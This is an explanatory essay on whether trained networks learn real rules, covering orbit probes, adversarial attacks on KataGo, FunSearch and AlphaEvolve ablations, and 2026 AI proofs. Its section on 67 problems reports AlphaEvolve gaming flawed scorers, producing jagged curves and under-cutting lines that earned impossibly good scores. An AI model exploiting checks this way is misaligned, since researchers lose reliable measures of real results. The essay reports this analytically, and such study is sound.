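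An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict so well without learning the underlying rule. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and over 99% of the moves the networks ranked first were legal. When the researchers then trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded only correct predictions of the next move, so it did not reward the network for distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves.

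### Better results from the same data

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues damaged the knowledge they were trying to measure, because their extra training changed the network's weights. In the force experiment, all the new examples had a star of the same mass. Internò and colleagues found that training on them erased much of the network's information about speed and distance.

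They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, using a *linear probe* to estimate the force as a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After extra training like Vafa's, the correlation was 0.05. A probe that used only the planets' positions reached 0.45, so much of the force calculation had taken place inside the network. The formula they recovered from the successful probe contained 1/r², plus a term that shouldn't be there.

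Extra training can also make a network seem to have learned something it hadn't. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. A linear probe could recover almost no information about the supernova's energy from inside the networks, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Extra training raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned to predict the energy during the test.

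A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues raised this objection before Internò's study appeared. A physicist who has learned Newton's law can apply it to a new problem after a few examples, but the orbit network couldn't, even if it stored information about the force. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what it means to have learned a law. Internò's results indicate that the network learned something about gravity, though Vafa's suggest that it did not learn the law in a form it could reuse.

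In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each direction into 7,000 narrow strips and given the network positions as strip labels instead of ordinary numbers. At the start of training, the labels of neighbouring strips had nothing in common. The network had to learn which strips were close together, and it learned this too roughly to calculate the distance that Newton's law requires.

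Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead. At first this made its long predictions worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random errors to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct them. It then predicted orbits better than networks that used labels.

The network still hadn't found Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). The network was fitting an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which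 is all Newton's law needs, but they don't provide a long curve to extend.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately because a long record of positions made it less sensitive to errors. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have rejected the one that calculated forces.

These experiments show that an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's law, but not that it would discover an unknown one. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two, and they had to know about force to look for it. Every planet also orbited a star of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The researchers speculate that a network with the true law would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which is plausible.

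### Gaps in superhuman play

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a leading Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program gets KataGo to build a group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that adversarial programs of this kind win more than 97% of games against KataGo, but that amateurs can easily beat them.

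More search did not solve the problem, since the attack could work even when KataGo searched through 10 million steps for each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness is probably not a quirk of one network. KataGo judges ordinary groups of stones very well, but it has not learned the general rule, which is the same for a ring as for any other shape.

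KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped only partly. A newly trained opponent that used a different kind of ring won 65% of its games against the improved program. After the developer added more positions, another opponent won 56%, even though KataGo was searching much more for each move. People can easily handle all these positions. The extra training seems to have improved KataGo's play in positions similar to the added ones without teaching it the general principle.

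Nobody has tested a person this way. The attacking program could play KataGo as often as it needed to, and KataGo learned nothing between games. Human experts might also have strange weaknesses, which someone could find by playing millions of games against an expert who forgot each one. But a person who lost a ring of stones twice would probably be more careful the third time.

Game programs can also learn ideas that are worth teaching. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that go beyond human knowledge and found positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, but the result would be surprising if AlphaZero had only stored a huge number of unrelated positions, because people couldn't learn much from a few of those.

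The chess concepts and the Go rings are consistent with each other if a network learns many partial rules, each reliable in the situations it was learned from. Some of these rules may be deeper than anything in the textbooks, while others fail in a position that a beginner could handle.

### Which findings apply to any trained network?

Some of these weaknesses come from how engineers built a particular system. The co-folding programs look up related proteins, so their predictions change little when a few amino acids are altered. AlphaFold learned from a database in which few proteins have two known shapes, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* notes that deep learning programs still tend to predict only one. The ring attack is specific to Go. None of these failures is evidence that Claude would make a comparable mistake.

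The orbit experiment is more widely relevant because the network was a transformer that learned, as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence. This training rewards any method that predicts well, whether or not it is the true rule. But the text used to train language models also states many rules outright. A chatbot can write down Newton's law because thousands of books contain it, and can then apply it if someone asks for the force on a planet.

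Recognising where a law applies is harder than knowing the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of planets in five solar systems. For each orbit, they supplied 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it distinguishes knowing a law from recognising it in unlabelled data.

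It is hard to tell whether any trained network has learned a rule. A network that has learned it can still give a wrong answer, as *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) also argues about networks that generate video. A right answer doesn't prove that the network has learned the rule unless a shortcut would have failed on that problem. Researchers can create such problems for a protein program by inventing a pocket that has never existed. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows everything that was in its training text.

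## When a language model works inside a search program, which part does the reasoning?

A combined system uses a language model to propose thousands or millions of small changes to a computer program, rather than to solve the problem in one attempt. It runs each new version and keeps the ones that score well. The final result may be far better than anything the model would have produced alone. The model, the search, the verifier and the people who set up the problem all contribute, and researchers can estimate how much each matters by removing or replacing one at a time.

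### The propose-and-score loop

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, has the simplest version of the loop. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it as follows:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program for the model to improve.
2. The software picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last. The prompt ends with the heading of a third version, and the language model writes the rest.
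3. The software runs the new version. If it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the software discards it.
4. Otherwise, the new version goes into a database with its score, and the cycle repeats.

The database contains several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. Every four hours, the software empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

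The language model, a Google model for writing code called Codey, did not change during the search and kept no memory of its earlier proposals. The database stored all the progress.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

On a 3-by-3 grid with rows and columns numbered 0, 1 and 2, three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their numbers are either all the same or all different. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no such line. The largest one on this grid has four points, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Mathematicians also want to know how large a cap set can be in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the number of possible sets has nearly 2,000 digits, so no computer could try them all.

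Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a short program that builds a cap set by considering points in order of priority and adding each one unless it would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The search began with a function that gives every point the same priority. If the program takes the points in numerical order, it accepts every point made up of 0s and 1s and rejects the rest, which gives 2⁸ = 256 points. The largest previously known set had 496. FunSearch found a function that produces 512, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

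The model can't have copied this set from its training data, since the set was larger than any previously known. But the model may not have understood cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it made little use of information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

People supplied an important idea partway through a related search. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. They can prove a minimum rate by finding *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch raised the proven minimum from 2.2180 to 2.2184 per dimension. The researchers then read its program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four symmetrical groups of three. They restricted the next searches to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger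 cases manageable, and the minimum rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after people interpreted the program.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger language models. According to Google DeepMind, it can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions. AlphaEvolve combines Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes many quick suggestions, with the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which makes fewer, better ones.

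AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a method with fewer that also works on blocks of larger matrices. The new method takes about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million when applied five levels deep to 1,024-by-1,024 complex matrices.

A program found the 48 multiplications by gradually adjusting numbers until they formed a valid method. The language models started with an ordinary version of this program and improved it through 15 successive changes. Some changes added random noise so that the program would explore more widely, and others penalised numbers that were not whole or half numbers. These are standard techniques, but the models had to choose suitable ones and combine them in working code.

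Google DeepMind also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Faster code for one operation cut the training time of Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve uses, by 1%. On the more than 50 mathematical problems in the same paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

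### What happened on 67 problems

The larger study, by Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues, is especially useful because it reports failures as well as successes. In most cases, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to search for the answer instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and AlphaEvolve scored it by the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

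AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers to most of the problems and improved on several. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, thinks an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, often without being experts in the field. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

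Two problems with known answers help to separate recall from search. One asks which function maximises a certain ratio, and the answer is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed this almost immediately, which Georgiev and colleagues took as a sign that the model had recognised the problem. The other asks for the best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, which is about 1.5675. The researchers stated it in an unfamiliar form that the models apparently did not connect with the published solution. AlphaEvolve reached only 1.508 by searching, and about 1.533 with hints, so it did worse than it would have by recalling the published solution.

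AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several open conjectures, but this is hard to interpret as a failure because the conjectures may be true. It clearly fell short on a puzzle about fitting squares inside a larger square, where it missed the best known arrangements for some of the larger numbers of squares.

The search also exploited flaws in the scoring. In one problem, the scorer calculated areas under a curve. Computers usually estimate such areas from a limited number of points, so the estimate can be far off if the curve is jagged enough. AlphaEvolve repeatedly produced highly irregular curves with impossibly good scores.

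Another problem was to find how few triangles a network can have for a given number of connections. The answers form a curve on a graph, and AlphaEvolve had to find 100 networks whose points lay as close to it as possible. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve found points whose connecting lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The researchers noticed the error because the score was better than the known optimum, and they replaced the straight lines with ones that can never pass below the curve.

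Neither result requires an intention to cheat, because a search for high scores tends to find flaws in the scorer that raise them. The scorer measured something slightly different from what the researchers intended, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that did well on that measure.

### Removing one part at a time

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to see how much that part matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several on FunSearch, using the search for an admissible set with 3,003 members as the test problem. They ran each version five times.

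| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, so the model saw only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton, so the model had to write more of the program | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, a weaker language model | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

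Five runs are too few to separate two successes from one or even none, so the sizes of the incomplete sets are more informative. StarCoder's were still large enough to beat the previous record for the growth of cap sets. Random edits did much worse, with sets still at least 240 members short after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had also worked hard to choose which random edits to allow, and kept finding cases they had missed. A language model makes this work unnecessary because it already tends to write useful code. FunSearch therefore needed a competent model, but not an exceptional one. Removing evolution or the human-written skeleton hurt the results especially badly.

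Stronger models matter more on some problems than others. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a fairly simple problem, but cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system with open-source code, reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The paper also reports that models anyone can download offered a good balance of quality and cost.

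*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) weakens the case for evolution. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best, and it did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

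This seems to conflict with the FunSearch ablation, but Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Codey, and a strong model may often write a good program without many rounds of improvement. Evolution can still help on hard problems. When Google DeepMind removed it from AlphaEvolve, results got worse on matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while none of the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran found one with more than 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so evolution may not explain the whole difference.

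Gideoni and colleagues' most important finding is that people can improve a result more by reformulating the problem than a program does by searching. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had reduced the best result under a standard formulation from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same value. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from the search.

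Advice also helps. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three when the prompt contained very few. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that much smaller Nikodym sets, a type of set of points, were possible, without explaining how to construct them. AlphaEvolve immediately found better sets, and eventually found ones as small as they had said were possible.

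No ablation can remove the verifier completely, since the system would then have no way to tell which program was best. This reliance on the verifier also limits what a discovery shows about the model. If only one proposal in 100,000 were an improvement, two million proposals would still contain about 20 improvements. A reliable verifier could pick those out and so produce a discovery, even though a person who was right that rarely would seem to be guessing.

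### AlphaProof

FunSearch needs a score that rises as a program gets better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that proving theorems was outside its scope because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, deals with this by practising on a huge number of problems, some easy enough for it to solve.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. A language model first translated mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, using a neural network to suggest steps and a search like AlphaZero's to explore them. Unlike Codey in FunSearch, this network was trained on the proofs it found that Lean accepted. Wrong translations did little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still useful for training.

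In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

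The comparison with human contestants is not exact. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, whereas contestants have to understand the ordinary wording. Contestants also get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. During that time, AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem and trained on them until it could solve the original. The translation helped, but it did not include ideas for the proof. The extra time is a weaker objection to the claim that AlphaProof can reason, because taking longer does not make a proof less valid.

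Georgiev and colleagues later used AlphaProof with AlphaEvolve. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google DeepMind's Deep Think model wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it.

### Narrow or general?

One can call these systems narrow, because a person has to write a new scorer for each problem, or general, because the same software works on any problem that has a scorer. FunSearch, for instance, needed only a different scorer and skeleton from the researchers to find a better rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. On one kind of test with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard method.

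The ablations support the narrow reading of the complete system. How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search, and AlphaEvolve doesn't choose the formulation. According to Google's tutorial, it can rewrite only the code between two markers, so it can't replace a badly chosen question. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems were well studied and had an obvious number to improve.

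The language model looks more like a general reasoner than the whole system does. The same models wrote useful code for geometry, data centres and chip circuits without retraining, whereas the random edits had to be designed carefully for a single problem. The system can therefore work on many kinds of problem mostly because of the models, while search and scoring often let it get better results than a model could in one attempt.

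The objection about scorers only partly applies to AlphaProof. Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, so a person only has to supply a formal statement of each new problem. This makes AlphaProof more general than a system for one kind of theorem, but it still can't work on a question that nobody has stated formally.

### Science without automatic scoring

On the narrow reading, success in mathematics is little evidence of how the system would do in sciences where nobody can score an idea automatically, because it could not begin work there. The same system could become useful in those sciences, on the general reading, once somebody built a simulator or an automated laboratory to do the scoring. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's main limitation was its need for an automatic evaluator, and that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated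 or automated.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the range of suitable problems is growing. Google DeepMind (2026) describes uses of AlphaEvolve in health research, physics and electricity grids. But the company chose these examples itself, and although they show that people can find ways to score more problems, they don't show that the system can work without a score.

Even when a score exists, it may be unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with programs that make a series of calls to a language model to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The same program can get different results each time, but the searches judged each candidate on only three passes through the problems. The programs they selected did noticeably worse on new problems. Every automated search chose a program that was less accurate than asking the model several times and taking the most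 common answer.

The searches had partly selected for luck. Suppose 100 programs all have a true accuracy of 60%, and chance typically moves a measured score by 5 percentage points. The best of the 100 will then appear to be about 72% accurate. Laboratory measurements vary by chance too, so a search through thousands of candidate drugs or materials could also select partly for luck. Repeating the test on the most promising candidates reduces the problem but takes more time and money.

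The speed of experiments is less of an obstacle than it was. The yeast robot Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day. At that rate, scoring the two million programs in FunSearch's largest searches would have taken more than five years. A few thousand proposals can be enough for AlphaEvolve, and those would take several days. This would work only for questions that such a robot could test.

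A language model can also do the scoring. AlphaEvolve allows this for qualities such as the simplicity of a program, though Google DeepMind had not optimised it for this use. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that their searches exploited. In the triangle problem, they could recognise a false success because mathematicians already knew the best possible score. A scientist working on an open question usually doesn't know that limit, and might have to do the experiment to find out that the score was wrong.

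## What do the mathematical discoveries of general-purpose models show?

General-purpose models can write out an argument in ordinary language, so they can start on a problem without anyone building a scorer first. By July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI language model could write proofs well enough to earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked under the contestants' rules and time limits, with no internet or software tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 out of 42 points for solving five of the six problems. A year earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had needed extra time, and people had to translate the problems for them.

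Scientific American describes the 2025 system as a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. The Decoder reports that critics wanted more detail about the model's design, training data and costs, and questioned how far the result would carry over to other fields.

Olympiad problems have known answers that good students can find within hours. In February 2026 OpenAI moved on to ten research problems with unpublished solutions. It thought at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth was correct until outside commentary persuaded it otherwise, which shows that without a verifier, a plausible proof can mislead even the people who submit it.

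Much bigger results followed during 2026:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points that lie exactly one unit apart.
- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, so that a smooth flow stops being smooth after a finite time.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems.
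- On November 20, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many steps some calculations need.
- On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

VP ≠ VNP can be explained with two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. On a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but it depends on the minus signs. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called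 this the year's most important result in his field so far.

The exponent of 9/4 sets the limit on improving Strassen's method for very large matrices. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by seven with his method and by about 4.76, or 2 to the power 9/4, with the best possible method. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would have made the factor four.

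Human contributions to these results varied widely. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, but *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) points out that they built on earlier human research. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof with Alpöge, raised questions about the origins of OpenAI's proof. The Riemann hypothesis and the October manuscripts are the most useful cases to compare, because one had an expert guiding the model throughout and the other had almost no guidance.

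### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the actual count is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the formula's error grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number. In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, called the critical line. These zeros determine how the count of primes departs from the formula.

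The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a similar but easier problem, about how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. The polynomial (x − 3)², for instance, is zero twice at x = 3, so this zero has *multiplicity* two. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity ten at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions, and a higher multiplicity would lower that limit further.

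Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, which means calculating how fast it changes. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so Stepanov's argument did not carry over to the primes.

Alpöge explains in his announcement how he and Claude got round this. He had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He chose the line of attack, which combined two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work to the right setting for the actual problem. He also recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

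Claude supplied most of the technical knowledge after that. The two were using *theta lifts*, which convert one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift partly served the purpose that multiplicity serves in Stepanov's argument. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that there were tens like it. He admits that he knows little about the area of number theory used in much of the proof, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

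By Alpöge's account, he did most of the framing and Claude did most of the reasoning within that frame. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little reason to understate his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics. His description of Claude's part is vague in places because he could not follow everything, and he warns that some of his summary, which he paraphrased from Claude's, may make no sense.

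*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's timeline runs for just under six weeks, from an announcement by OpenAI on October 6 to November 16. The project therefore started partly because a mathematician at another company saw what OpenAI's AI result might be useful for.

### What the 17 million lines show

Alpöge released only the Lean code. Claude could produce a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the release, at 17 million lines, is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

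The proof's size made errors in the checking software a greater concern than usual. Two of the programs the Lean and Mathlib communities used each come with a formal proof that the program cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy so that any code hidden in the original files could not run. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

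Most of that length was unnecessary. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein confirmed it too. The 17 million lines are therefore good evidence that Claude can keep a huge formal project consistent, but a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem required. A person with Claude's speed might also write down the first proof that worked and shorten it later.

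Claude's attempt at the same problem in August gives some idea of what it could do with less help. Anthropic employees asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, when the first run failed, told it to believe in itself. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that it then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and wrote 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the critical line than anyone had proved before. Anthropic calls this result an unintended by-product of the request.

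Human input was mostly encouragement, according to the technology site TechSpot. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. So Claude could apparently contribute an original idea without an expert's guidance, though the full proof came only with such guidance. The two attempts aren't a controlled experiment, because Claude may have improved between August and November, and OpenAI had published a useful argument by November.

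### About 4,000 problems and 372 results

In October, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and organised the resulting papers into 372 groups, each on one problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. For most of the results, OpenAI gave a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

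Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release four days later:

| Feature of the release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved | 63% of 372, or about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78, or 21% |
| Results withdrawn | 3 |
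| Other results that needed repairs | 14 |
| Rough computing cost of each result | $100 to $1,000 |

Only a small share of the October results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying a large number of objects. Blumberg explained the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture this way. Most of the results needed an argument, because nobody can prove a statement about infinitely many cases by checking them one at a time. The low cost also makes it unlikely that the model reached the results by sheer quantity of search. Leech and colleagues contrast that cost with OpenAI's earlier use of 10,000 agents at once.

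The results cover most of the broad areas of mathematics. They include 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-generated ranking by importance, and Leech and colleagues judge at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

OpenAI also reported how many problems it had tried, which companies often leave out. When it announced ten results in July, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. The October figure rules out the explanation that OpenAI tried a weak system on an enormous list of problems and reported the few it happened to solve. If the model could solve only one open problem in a thousand, 4,000 attempts would produce about four results.

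OpenAI also published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Even a short prompt can contain valuable help, as AlphaEvolve's did in the search for Nikodym sets. A prompt that reveals whether a conjecture is true, for example, would save the model from trying to prove a false conjecture or disprove a true one. At the time of the analysis, nobody had independently confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

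The October release is still better evidence of general reasoning than the Riemann proof, because the model worked mostly alone on problems from many fields and the record includes its failures. The Riemann proof is only one success, and Alpöge supplied much of what the framing criterion requires. The proof better shows how far a model can develop a single argument, since Claude connected several parts of number theory that its human partner had not mastered.

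### How general were the models?

A model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence of general reasoning if its developers prepared it heavily for mathematics, because the success is then less surprising. If a chatbot had been trained on as many machine-checked proofs as AlphaProof, its theorems would resemble the achievements of a system built for mathematics, even though the chatbot could also do unrelated tasks such as writing letters.

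| Result | Model | Public at the time? | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental reasoning model | No | None during the contest |
| Erdős conjecture, May 2026 | OpenAI's general-purpose model | No | Little beyond posing the question |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Alpöge worked with the model |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | Research version of Claude | No | Mostly encouragement |
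| October 2026 manuscripts | OpenAI's internal model | No | Usually one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Research version of Claude | No | An expert's guidance for about six weeks |

Most of the models were not public, so outsiders could not test them on other tasks. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies the October system only as an "internal frontier model". *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. The Jacobian counterexample is an exception: Smithsonian magazine identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use.

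OpenAI's denials of special training make it unlikely that the Olympiad or Erdős model was a specialised theorem-prover. But a model trained on many subjects can be trained more on mathematics than on anything else. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can check the answers to many problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much of their models' training consists of such problems.

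Without those figures, we can't tell how far these problems were from the models' training. We can reasonably conclude that the models can reason across mathematics, which is already a broad field. Number theory, geometry and the equations of fluids differ in subject matter and methods, and few mathematicians do original work in all three. But every result in these areas needs a proof, and this shared standard of success is what developers can most easily use in training.

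### Letters in cipher

Success outside mathematics would help show whether the models' abilities depend on proofs. Historical ciphers are a good example because solving them also requires knowledge of old languages, spelling and events. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

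In a typical diplomatic or military cipher of that period, numbers stand for letters, syllables or whole words. A solver might guess that a common number means "the", then check whether that makes sense everywhere else the number occurs. Each correct guess makes the next one easier. Guesses about the content help too, since a letter to a general in wartime probably mentions troops and places.

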